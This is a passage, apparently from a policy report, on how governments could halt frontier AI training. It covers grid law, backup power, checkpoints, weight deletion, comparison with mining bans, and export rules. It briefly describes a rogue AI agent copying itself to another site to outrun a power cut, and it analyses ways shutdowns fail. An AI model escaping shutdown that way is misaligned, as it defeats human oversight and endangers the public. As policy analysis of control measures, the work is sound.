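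Researchers have identified five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty locating the hardware, backup power, and uncertainty about who has the legal authority and which institution would act. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal. Grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and nobody wrote them for a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI could have copied itself to another site.

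The legal gap also applies to training runs, almost unchanged, because electricity law does not distinguish between training a model and running one. The problem of backup power applies too, at least at sites that have enough of it. The difficulty of finding the hardware mostly does not, because the study is about models in use, which can run at many more and much smaller sites than training runs can.

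The greatest difference between stopping an escaped agent and stopping a training run is how much speed matters. An escaped agent can do serious damage in an afternoon, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can move faster than officials can issue an order. A training run takes weeks or months. If officials need ten days to get a court order and the generators then run for two more, the developer gains twelve days of training, which might matter if the run was nearly finished. Usually, though, officials could tolerate a delay that would make a power cut useless against an escaped agent.

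A developer's cloud provider could also help enforce a shutdown. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the company that can switch them off is not the one that wants to keep training. A provider with thousands of other customers has little reason to defy a court for one developer. Cloud providers would be less help against Google or SpaceX, which train models on their own sites.

### What American officials can order now

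The strongest federal power over the electricity supply is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the energy secretary order temporary changes in the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as authority to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. The secretary can use it in wartime or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes".

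An emergency order can come quickly. On 11 October 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, asked for emergency help with a week of high demand while many power plants were down for maintenance. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced the order the next day, effective from 13 to 16 October. Among other things, the order allowed PJM to tell large customers to run their backup generators as a last resort before a blackout.

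Such an order is meant to free electricity for homes and hospitals by moving a data center from the grid to its own generators, so the computers stay on. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), a similar order from July, explicitly requires backup resources to operate during the emergency, except generators that serve critical needs, such as those at hospitals and defense sites. PJM's request for the original version of that order covered sites with a peak load of at least 50 MW, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). That threshold would have included every large AI campus in the region.

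The government issued seven orders of this kind in the summer of 2026, but the Congressional Research Service could not establish how much grid operators had used them. PJM came close to using one on the evening of 2 July. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generators ran under emergency orders in Florida in February. The Department of Energy estimates that more than 35 GW of backup generation remains unused nationwide. That capacity could help prevent blackouts, but it also gives an idea of how much load could keep running without the grid.

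There is good reason to doubt that a court would let the secretary use section 202(c) to cut off an AI site completely, although the wording is broad and a government lawyer might argue that a dangerous training run falls under "other causes". In September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from retiring. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the department may step in only when the grid's reliability is at risk and the department itself has to act at once. The case was about a power plant, not a customer, so it doesn't decide the question, but a training run that uses its normal amount of electricity poses no such risk. The department has used section 202(c) for 39 events since 2000, mostly to keep power plants running or connect grids, and once to trim vegetation near power lines. Ordering a utility to stop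 serving a customer because of the software the customer runs would be a new use of the section.

Congress has also given the energy secretary powers to act in a "grid security emergency", which the president can declare after a cyberattack, a physical attack or a severe solar storm, or when one is imminent. These powers might apply if an AI agent were attacking the grid, but they would be hard to apply to a developer that was only training a model.

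Grid operators can already cut off customers without a special order. When electricity runs short and nothing else works, they tell utilities to disconnect some customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. Texas extended this power over large customers with Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, which some news reports called a "kill switch" law. New customers of at least 75 MW that connect after the end of 2025 must generally have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during such a shortage. The state's grid operator can also direct large customers with enough backup generation to reduce their demand or run on their own supply.

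The Texas law solves part of the physical problem, since a utility there can disconnect a new AI site remotely. But the law allows this only when the grid is short of power, and it doesn't cover sites that connected earlier. A customer can also comply by switching to its own generators. That is enough to protect the grid, because a data center running on diesel draws no more grid power than one that has shut down. A government trying to stop a training run, however, needs to know whether the computers are still running, which it can't tell from the utility's meter.

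New federal standards may make data centers harder to force off the grid. After the July event, a PJM official complained that data centers are "disconnecting too early". Regulators have ordered NERC to write the first rules for large computing sites by the end of 2026, and PJM expects further rules in 2027 to require these sites to stay connected through minor disturbances. According to Wharton, NERC's draft would register the owners and operators of high-voltage sites of 50 MW or more, including those that train AI models or mine cryptocurrency. Registration would give officials a contact at each site, which would be useful in a shutdown, but no new right to cut off the power.

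Congress could create that right. According to Colgan and colleagues, current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and include too little about how to carry out that decision. For example, DW explains that the "kill switch" Representative Ted Lieu has discussed would have the AI company disable or slow its own systems, and no one would physically cut the power. That might be adequate for a cooperative company that has lost control of an agent, but it does nothing about a company that refuses. Still, a government planning to halt training would have time to pass a law first, unlike officials facing an escaped agent.

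### When the fuel runs out

A site running on diesel can't operate for long after a government disconnects it. A one-gigawatt campus would burn 1.7 million gallons a day, which would require about 190 tanker trucks, or one every eight minutes. Police could stop the trucks at the gate, and most fuel suppliers would probably refuse to send them once they knew about the government's order. Gottlieb says data center owners are looking at ways to run for up to six months during an outage. On diesel alone, the campus would use about 300 million gallons in that time, far more than it could reasonably store.

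A gas plant gets its fuel through a pipeline rather than by truck, and the pipeline has valves outside the site. Gas is hard to store in large amounts, so the turbines would stop soon after the pipeline company closed a valve. Officials would also need the authority to order the closure, and the company might ask for the same kind of court order that the electric utility wanted. If the site also had a grid connection, officials would have to cut off both supplies at about the same time.

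If officials can enter the site, they don't have to cut off its power supplies. The supplies all meet inside the campus, where switches connect them to the computer halls. A few inspectors with a court order, an electrician and some police officers could turn off the halls even if the generators kept running. Malaysian police do roughly the same at illegal mines, and a frontier AI site is a known building with a legal owner and staff who would want to avoid prison. The staff could also shut down the equipment without damaging the cooling system.

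The main obstacle to entering would be getting the court order. The NAACP's lawsuit shows how slow a contested case can be, although a judge would probably move faster if the federal government asked and could show serious danger. Once the court issued the order, backup power would make very little difference.

Cutting the grid connection is more useful once the chips are off. Inspectors can't stay in every computer hall for months, and an operator could switch the chips back on when they left. If the utility has disconnected the site and any fuel pipeline is closed, the owner has no practical way to restart a long training run there without bringing in fuel by truck, which someone would notice.

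## What is lost and what is kept when the machines stop

A sudden stop does almost no damage to a cryptocurrency mine or an AI training run. But a closed mine has only machines and no unfinished product, whereas the files at a closed AI site let the developer continue the run next week or next year.

### Mining has no memory

*Double spend races* (2017), a paper on the mathematics of Bitcoin, turns the independence of a miner's guesses into a rule about how long the miner waits for the next block. If W is the waiting time, then

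P(W > s + t | W > s) = P(W > t)

A miner who has already waited s minutes without finding a block is as likely to wait more than t minutes longer as a miner who has just started. Mathematicians call such a process memoryless. It follows that P(W > t) = e^(−αt), where W is the miner's wait in minutes and α is the average number of blocks the miner finds per minute.

A miner with 1% of the world's hashrate finds a block about every 17 hours, since the whole network finds one every ten minutes. After 30 hours without a block, the average remaining wait is still 17 hours. If the power then fails for a day, the miner misses about 1.4 blocks, or 4.5 bitcoins at the late November 2026 rate, and loses nothing else. To start again, the machines need only the latest block, which other computers on the network can supply.

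### What a checkpoint contains

A training run does accumulate progress, and a checkpoint saves it. Along with the model's weights, the checkpoint needs to include data from the optimizer, the program that adjusts them. The optimizer keeps running averages of its recent corrections to each weight and uses them to steady the next ones. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for making checkpoints smaller, warns that leaving out these averages can cause large spikes in the model's error when training resumes. Developers also save a more precise copy of the weights, because the chips do most of their arithmetic with rounded numbers and very small corrections would be lost in the rounding.

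The rest of the checkpoint takes up little space. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the step count, the learning-rate schedule (which controls the size of the corrections), and the state of the random-number generator. The developer also has to record how far the run has got through its data.

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per weight for a typical run, which comes to 14 terabytes for a model with one trillion weights.

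| What the checkpoint stores | Bytes per weight | Size | Time to send at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded weights | 2 | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| Precise weights | 4 | 4 TB | 53 minutes |
| Two running averages | 8 | 8 TB | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB | 3 hours 7 minutes |

The number of bytes per weight varies a little with the method. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives 16, but that figure covers everything in the chips' memory, including the latest corrections, which nobody needs to save. The Muon optimizer keeps one running average instead of two, which brings the total down to 10 bytes, according to *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup on a Korean cluster of 504 GPUs, gives a measured size of about 1.3 TB for each checkpoint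 of a model with 102 billion weights, or 12.7 bytes per weight.

A 14 TB checkpoint, which holds the results of months of work by tens of thousands of chips, fits on a single large hard drive. Saving it within a well-equipped site takes much less time than sending it elsewhere. The storage system Meta used for its Llama 3 models could write 2 TB per second, fast enough to save all 14 TB in seven seconds.

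### How much work a sudden stop destroys

Developers save checkpoints often because their own hardware keeps failing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model with 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 GPUs, reports that the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

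Larger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later experience. A job on about 32,000 GPUs did useful work 95% to 97% of the time. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes and a full restart takes about ten, which leaves 44% of the time for training. The much smaller Korean cluster ran for an average of 56 hours between failures.

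A developer who saves too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure, and one who saves too often wastes time on saving. The usual guide is the Young-Daly rule. If each save takes time δ, the interval between saves is T, and the average time between failures is M, then the share of time lost is roughly

δ/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is there because a failure destroys, on average, the work of half an interval. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

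T = √(2δM)

If a save takes 30 seconds and failures come every three hours, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 10,800) ≈ 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A sudden stop therefore loses about seven minutes of work on average. At the break-even rate for a one-gigawatt AI site, seven minutes of computing is worth about $125,000, compared with $24.5 million for each day the site stands idle.

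Operators don't always follow the rule. For most of its run, the Korean cluster saved every 134 minutes, although the formula gives 45. Its 23 abnormal stops destroyed an average of 59 minutes of work each, and reloading took another 33 minutes. The operators had little reason to save more often, since by the same formula they lost 2.2% of the training time with their long interval and would have lost 1.3% with the best one.

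A power cut can destroy more work than a broken chip can. To recover quickly, some developers keep their newest saved state in the servers' own memory, but Han and colleagues note that a power failure across a whole rack wipes those copies, leaving only older ones in remote storage. The system Salpekar and colleagues describe writes to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so cutting power to the entire cluster would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average.

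If officials give notice of a shutdown, the developer loses almost nothing. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a developer that lost a lot of progress on one model because it saved too rarely. For its next large model, it saved more often and added a way to store the current state before a planned stop. Even without notice, a site with a few minutes of battery power might have time for a final save.

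Careless developers can still lose work when a machine stops. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model built by a small team, reports that the team lost the final checkpoint of an earlier model when the server shut itself down. A frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake is unlikely to keep only one copy.

### Stopping part of a cluster

Because the chips in a training run depend on one another, switching off part of an AI cluster can stop the whole run, whereas the rest of a mine would keep mining. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 480 GPUs, where the whole job had to be restarted whenever a single GPU failed. Officials who could cut the power to only one of several linked buildings might therefore stop a run that used them all.

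The interruption would usually be temporary. The K2 team kept four spare servers ready to replace broken ones. After a larger loss, engineers can divide the checkpoint among fewer chips and resume training. A developer that lost half its chips would need roughly twice as long to finish, so a government that wanted to stop the run would have to shut down the remaining chips too.

Newer methods avoid much of the waiting. Salpekar and colleagues divide a cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own complete copy of the model. When one group fails, the others keep training while it restarts. In their test with 98,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

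Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method in which each group of chips trains at its own pace, and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a cluster with 16 groups kept 86% of its capacity in useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink when chips failed and grow again when they returned. The researchers had only about a thousand real chips and simulated the failures, so nobody yet knows whether the method would do as well at full scale. If it does, training will continue when part of a cluster is switched off and slow down in proportion, much as mining does when part of a mine is switched off.

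### A stop that somebody has to maintain

A power cut pauses a training run without ending it. The saved files remain intact without electricity, and the developer can resume once it has chips, power and permission again. To prevent the model from ever being finished, an authority must therefore keep the stop in place indefinitely.

A miner can restart too, but each day of a mining ban reduces power use, and those savings remain even if the ban later collapses. If a halt to training collapses after a year, the developer finishes the same model a year late. That delay could be valuable, for instance if researchers used it to find out how dangerous the model would be, but it would not have prevented the model.

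A government that stops a training run late has to enforce the stop more tightly than one that stops it early, because the developer needs less computing to finish. Suppose a developer has completed 95% of a run of 10^27 operations when the order arrives. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, small enough that satellites might miss it, would need about four years for the whole run but only ten weeks for the last 5%, if the developer could get a checkpoint there.

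### Using an unfinished model

The developer may not need to finish the run. An unfinished model's usefulness depends partly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it toward the end so that the weights settle, and test scores often jump when this happens. In the older approach, which Meta used for Llama 3, the learning rate falls gradually along a curve the developer fixes in advance. Many developers now hold it constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final stage.

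With a constant learning rate, the developer can turn almost any checkpoint into a finished model by running the short final stage on a copy while the main run continues. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open Japanese models, gives an example. The first phase of training for a model with about 8 billion weights had three million steps. The developers made finished versions at one, two and three million steps, using the last 100,000 steps before each point as the final stage. Scores rose quickly during all three final stages.

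If a frontier run behaved the same way, a developer stopped two-thirds of the way through could produce a finished but weaker model with about another 3% of the computation planned for the whole phase. Even that may be unnecessary, since *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models that skipped the final stage did worse at first but better after fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

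*EvoLM* (2025), by contrast, found that checkpoints from partway through a long run did worse on general questions and mathematics than models that had completed a shorter run on the same amount of data. The researchers attributed this partly to the missing final stage of training. The finding does not necessarily contradict the Japanese results, because the Japanese developers added that stage before they called a model finished. Together, the two studies suggest that a raw checkpoint is a poor substitute for a finished model but that a modest amount of extra training closes much of the gap. All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's best, so they are weak evidence about a frontier run.

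A well-known example at a larger scale is Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights. In April 2025 Meta announced that Behemoth already beat three leading competitors on science and mathematics tests, although it was "still training". *llama 4*, a page on a personal website, reports that Meta later abandoned the model because it performed poorly, so the test results may have overstated its ability. Even so, Meta had already used Behemoth, which it never released, as a teacher for the smaller models that it released on the day of the announcement.

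An unfinished model usually lacks the later training that makes it useful as an assistant or an agent. For the largest Llama 3 model, each round of fine-tuning on example answers took no more than about 9,000 steps, while the main run was scheduled for 1.2 million. Developers now put much more computation into this later training, so a developer stopped today would have more of it left to do. But it could do that work in stages and on fewer chips than the main run needed, and a halt that covered only the main run would not prevent this.

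### Why nobody can verify that every copy is gone

A government could go beyond a pause and order the developer to delete its checkpoints. Inspectors could watch the developer delete the files, but they couldn't confirm that no other copies existed. Barnett calls verifying that a model's weights have been deleted an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already produces many copies across different chips and storage systems.

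A power cut erases the copies of the model in the chips' own memory but not the ones in storage. The K2 team deliberately kept 360 checkpoints from a single run. On the Korean cluster, stored data grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, nearly 400 times the size of one checkpoint, mainly because of checkpoints. Running the model doesn't require the optimizer's averages or the higher-precision copy of the weights. By Barnett's figures, the weights of the leading open models take up about 1 TB, which fits on a portable drive.

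Computer scientists can show that one device has erased its memory. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector's computer makes the device fill its memory with new data and then tests whether the data is there. If the new data takes up all the space, nothing else can remain. The device could cheat by having another computer work out the answers, so most earlier methods required inspectors to isolate it during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proved that isolation is unnecessary as long as the device's connection to the other computer is slow enough.

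But a developer could pass this test on every server in the building and still have a copy in a safe across town. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of how to remove training data from a model's history, has a similar limit. Its method can show that one store no longer holds the data, but not that the data is gone from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies.

Close monitoring from the first day of training would help, but it would not guarantee that the weights stay secure. Barnett notes that even with tamper-proof logs, somebody might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and that the developer would find this much easier than an outsider would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may find it easy to confirm that a data center's chips are secure against theft but harder to confirm that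 its weights are. Stealing a large number of chips requires physically moving them, whereas weights can be copied over a network.

An order to delete could still be worthwhile inside one country. It would reduce the number of copies, and employees who knew about a hidden one would risk prosecution if they kept quiet. It would do much less to reassure a rival government, which can't question those employees and has to consider that the state itself might have kept a copy.

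### The advantages of a reversible stop

A halt is also easier to order because the checkpoint survives. If cutting the power destroyed a run worth billions of dollars, officials would hesitate until they were almost certain of the danger, and the developer would fight much harder. With the checkpoint saved, officials can stop the run, investigate, and let it resume if they were wrong. American judges also consider whether a temporary order would cause irreparable harm, and a developer that still had its checkpoints could claim lost time and money but not a lost model. This is an inference from how training works, since nobody has compared how governments or companies respond to reversible and irreversible orders to stop training.

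Barnett also thinks a halt should ideally let people keep using existing models for inference, because this would lower its economic cost and make it politically easier. A developer would then still have its customers and its unfinished work, which might persuade it to wait instead of defying the order. But the unfinished work would be valuable and usable only after the halt, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep lobbying to end it.

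An unfinished training run would lose value over time, however. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, starting again after a one-year halt would take a third of the original computation, which is less than it would take to finish any run that was under two-thirds complete. At the fastest rate, starting again would take less computation than finishing even a run that was 98% complete.

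This calculation assumes that research continues during the halt and that the new methods don't work on old checkpoints. The better they work on old checkpoints, the more value those checkpoints would keep. Either way, if a halt lasted for years and allowed research to continue, the falling cost of a new run would eventually become a bigger problem than the unfinished models in storage.

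## Moving the work elsewhere

Miners escaped China's ban by moving their machines. They had no unfinished work to save, and the machines could earn the same money anywhere with cheap power. A developer whose AI site is closed during a training run does have work to save, and can send a checkpoint overseas in a few hours. The chips are harder to move because they depend on a building that took a year or more to plan, power and cool. The developer would therefore have to finish the run on other machines, and the outcome would depend on how many suitable ones there are abroad and who controls them.

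### How much of China's ban leaked

Leakage is the share of a ban's effect that disappears because the activity moves or the equipment finds another use. George and colleagues measured it for China's ban through electricity use. They took the four provinces with about 90% of Chinese mining (Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and Yunnan) and compared them with the rest of the country:

effect of the ban = change in mining provinces − change in other provinces

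The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all of China equally. The monthly data ran from January 2018 to July 2023, and the researchers also adjusted for weather, the seasons and each province's existing trend. Pandemic lockdowns and energy-saving targets did not account for the result. The method uses miners' internet addresses only to tell mining provinces from the others, so the proxy servers that distort the hashrate map have little effect on the result.

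After the ban, each mining province used 1,170 GWh less electricity a month, a fall of about 5%. The four provinces together used 4,679 GWh less a month, or 0.59% of China's total. That reduction is roughly what six one-gigawatt AI campuses would use.

Sichuan, where officials had promised a "dragnet-style investigation", was the only one of the four with no measurable fall. George and colleagues suggest that its miners went underground, using small dams that regulators couldn't see, or that the province enforced the ban leniently at first. The first explanation is a little odd, because power hidden from regulators should also be missing from the statistics, so a move to it would look like a fall. Perhaps many of these mines had always bought power directly from dams and never appeared in the figures.

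Customs records show that Chinese exports of mining equipment to the main mining countries rose 30% relative to exports of similar products, such as scanners and keyboards, and the United States accounted for the increase. American imports of mining machines rose 58% by a similar comparison. The machines went mostly to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

Electricity use then rose by 416 GWh a month, or 2.4%, in each of the five main American mining states. Household use did not rise, so the increase came from businesses. Old coal plants supplied much of the extra power by running 1.8 hours longer a day.

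To calculate leakage, George and colleagues put Chinese provinces and American states into a single model. Its estimate of the fall in each Chinese mining province is about 45% larger than the earlier one, which lowers the leakage:

leakage = (5 states × 419 GWh) ÷ (4 provinces × 1,692 GWh) ≈ 31%

For electricity from fossil fuels, the figure is 37%. These percentages are approximate, since the separate estimates for the two countries, 4,679 GWh saved and 2,078 GWh added, imply leakage of 44%. The recorded shipments also seem too small to explain the added electricity use. Extra imports from China were about $39 million a month, which at $5,000 a machine would buy 7,800 machines drawing 25 MW. Two years of such shipments would still fall well short of the roughly 2,800 MW that the five states added on average. Either most of the machines came by other routes, or some of the added electricity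 use was unrelated to the ban.

The calculation also leaves out every country except China and the United States. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) describes Kazakhstan as the main refuge for miners and links their arrival to power cuts there. George and colleagues found little change in mining outside the United States, but they averaged Kazakhstan with Russia, Iran, Malaysia and Canada, which could hide a jump in one of them.

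Hashrate, the number of guesses the network makes per second, is a better guide than electricity use to whether an AI halt would work, because a halt fails if a foreign developer finishes the same model, however little electricity that takes. The network's hashrate was nearly back to its old level by December 2021, so almost none of the ban's effect on it lasted, even though most of the effect on electricity use did.

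### Why mining grows back

Bitcoin's own software helps to undo a mining ban through its regular reset of the target for a winning guess:

new target = old target × (minutes the last 2,016 blocks took ÷ 20,160)

If 38% of the machines go offline just after a reset, blocks arrive more slowly and the next reset comes after 23 days instead of 14. Until then, the remaining miners earn no more per day than before, because each guess still has the same chance of winning. At the reset, the target rises by 61%, which raises each remaining miner's income by the same percentage.

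Profits rise faster than revenue because the electricity bill stays the same. At the late November 2026 hashprice of $25.93, a megawatt of recent machines brings in $1,920 a day and uses $1,200 of electricity. With 61% more revenue, the owner would clear about $1,900 a day instead of $720. A megawatt of older machines, which now loses $70 a day, would clear about $620. Retired machines would be worth plugging in again in any country that allowed mining.

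As Ibañez and colleagues explain, the network pays out the same number of new bitcoins however many miners take part. If a ban removes some miners, the rest divide the same reward, and the higher income attracts more machines until mining is barely profitable again. If the price of bitcoin and the cost of power haven't changed, the hashrate returns to its old level. The 2021 recovery fits this account but doesn't prove it, because bitcoin's price roughly doubled between July and November that year, which would have attracted miners anyway.

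Miners can restore the network's computing power with new machines as well as those moved out of China. Ibañez and colleagues put the life of a mining machine at two to five years, so miners soon have to replace much of their equipment, and they can send the new machines wherever mining is legal. AI chips also go out of date quickly. If one large country stopped buying them for training, factories would still make them, and buyers elsewhere could get them sooner and perhaps more cheaply. Developers not covered by the halt might also gain customers and engineers.

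But AI has no rule that pays the remaining developers 61% more when 38% of the industry stops. Their gain would depend on whether customers wanted a better model than those still available, and on whether investors thought their own government might halt training too. AI training would probably recover more slowly than mining did, though this is an inference with no case to test it on.

### Chips that found other work

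Miners can also evade a restriction without moving anything, if their chips have other uses. A test came on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum replaced proof of work with a system that chooses who adds the next block according to how much of the currency they have pledged as collateral. The change immediately made Ethereum mining worthless, but its miners owned GPUs, which can also mine several smaller coins.

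George and colleagues looked for a sudden jump at the moment of the switch, in both American electricity use and the hashrates of other coins. Coins that GPUs can mine, such as Ethereum Classic, Ravencoin and Ergo, had some of the largest one-day increases in their history. Bitcoin, which needs ASICs, had no such jump. Five coins together gained 245 trillion guesses per second, compared with the 830 trillion that Ethereum had lost, so about 30% of the reduction was offset almost at once.

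They call that figure a rough approximation, partly because a guess takes more computation on some coins than on others. It may also be too high, because two of the five coins, Litecoin and Dogecoin, are mined mostly with ASICs. Without those two, the figure drops to 22%. On the other hand, it leaves out GPUs that their owners later sold or put to other uses.

The electricity estimates are harder to believe. American use fell by an estimated 6.8 to 16.6 GWh per hour, depending on how many days the researchers included. Even the lower figure is about 60 TWh a year, roughly three times what Ghana uses, yet the same study likens Ethereum's entire worldwide consumption to Ghana's. Some of the drop was probably due to ordinary September weather that the adjustments missed. The 30% figure doesn't depend on these estimates because it comes from hashrates alone.

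The smaller coins could not have absorbed all of Ethereum's GPUs at a profit. Each coin also pays a fixed reward, so every GPU that joined reduced the income of the others. AI chips have a much larger alternative market, because they can also serve AI models to customers, render video or run scientific models.

George and colleagues cautiously conclude from the two cases that AI data centers will be less able to relocate than mines, which often sit in containers, because owners invest more in cooling and fiber-optic connections. They expect AI hardware to be easier to repurpose than mining hardware, and the work to move easily because cloud companies can send it to whichever site they like. They make these remarks in a discussion of carbon emissions, and the study has no data on AI.

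Whether reuse counts as leakage depends on the policy's aim. A government that wants to cut emissions gains little if a training cluster switches to answering customers' questions. If the aim is only to stop training, the switch is harmless and reduces the operator's losses from complying, although the chips still work and could be used to restart training.

### Moving a cluster

A large cluster of AI chips is light enough to move by air. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack that developers have used widely since 2025, holds 72 chips, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws around 120 kW. A cluster of 100,000 such chips fills about 1,400 racks and weighs about 1,900 tonnes, which a large cargo plane could carry in 20 loads. Mining machines drawing the same power would weigh perhaps 700 tonnes.

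The hardware is harder to install than to fly in. A mining machine cools itself with fans and needs only a power supply and a slow internet connection, so it can run in a barn. An AI rack of this kind needs pipes that bring liquid to the chips, a cooling plant outside to remove the heat, a floor that can bear the load, and very fast links to every other rack. An ordinary data center, built for racks of 10 kW or so, can't support it. The cluster of 100,000 chips also needs about 170 MW for the racks alone, which in many places means waiting years for a grid connection.

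The fastest known construction of a large site is a useful lower limit on how long a move would take. In 2024 xAI got its first 100,000 GPUs running in Memphis in 122 days, starting with an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines because the grid connection wasn't ready. Most large sites take well over a year. A developer fleeing a halt would be unlikely to beat xAI's time, since it would first have to find a willing host country and get the chips past customs in its home country.

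A developer facing a halt of a few months would therefore be better off waiting. If it expected the halt to last for years, moving could be worthwhile, although by then it might prefer to leave the old chips behind and order new ones for the foreign site. The government that ordered the halt would anticipate either plan and could forbid the export of the chips, which Beijing never seems to have tried with mining machines.

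### Using chips that are already abroad

Renting an existing cluster is quicker. Few are empty, because idle chips are expensive for their owners, so the developer would have to outbid the current tenants or wait for new capacity.

A large company might be able to move its training abroad without outbidding anyone for chips. Suppose it serves customers from a site in Europe and trains in the United States, and an American order forbids training. It could serve the customers from its American chips and train in Europe, without moving any hardware. George and colleagues have this sort of shift in mind when they say that cloud companies can easily move work between sites. The swap only helps if the European site has enough closely linked chips for a frontier run and the order applies to places rather than companies.

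Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and Congress could forbid them to carry out or host frontier training anywhere. China's mining ban had no such reach. Even so, an American order would miss clusters owned by foreign companies and governments. China has its own cloud companies and chipmakers. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a very large campus with American partners, and an American order might apply to the partners but not to the buildings.

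*Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes work on training a model with about one trillion weights on Europe's shared public supercomputers, which engineers had considered unfeasible. A model of that size isn't necessarily at the frontier, because capability also depends on the amount of training data. Europe's largest public supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each similar to an H100. At 40% of their rated speed, they would need about 20 months for a run of 10^27 operations, even if the scientists who share the machine gave up all their time on it.

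### The American rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the United States began to control who may use its chips in other countries' data centers. Chinese companies had been barred from buying the best American chips but could rent them over the internet in third countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, lists stopping these companies from training advanced models among its aims.

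A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that it knows will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data center that buys chips for permitted customers also needs a license if it later starts serving a Chinese developer on a large scale. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

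Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chips. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take about 50 years to complete a run of 10^27 operations, so no developer could train a frontier model on the access the rule leaves unrestricted. The rule counts data centers that share work over a network as one, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among linked buildings.

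The rule also requires licenses for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that the chips will end up with someone else. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

American officials can make the owner of a cluster in Malaysia choose between one customer and all future deliveries of Nvidia chips, even though they can't switch the cluster off themselves. This gives them far more control over foreign computing capacity than any government had over mining. An owner who expects to replace the hardware every few years will usually drop the customer. The threat would work less well on an owner who needed the current cluster only for one last training run.

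As written, though, the rule would not stop an American developer from moving abroad. Its restrictions depend on where a customer has its headquarters. What the chips compute is largely irrelevant, apart from an exemption for systems that recommend products or social media posts. American companies can even send chips to the five new countries without a license if they meet reporting requirements. To enforce a halt, officials would have to base the rule on training instead of nationality, and would then need a way to find out what each cluster was doing. They would also have no control over data centers that run on Huawei's chips.

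The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government had never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that the repeal removes the export category for model weights. American export law still has detailed rules for chips, which are slow to move, but it no longer has a standing category for weights, which a developer can send abroad in an afternoon. Officials could still write to an individual company, as they did to Anthropic in June, but they would have to do so before the company sent the weights.

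### Training across distant sites

A developer that couldn't find one large foreign cluster might try to combine several smaller ones, but communication between them would be slow. In ordinary training, every group of chips has to share its proposed corrections to the weights at every step. For a model with 671 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 1.3 TB, which takes about 50 hours to send over a 60-megabit connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model of that size this way would take 5,000 years.

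Google DeepMind's DiLoCo methods avoid most of this traffic. Each site has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, H. It then reports how far its weights have moved. A central program averages the reports and uses the result to update a shared copy:

average movement = mean over all sites of (weights H steps ago − weights now)

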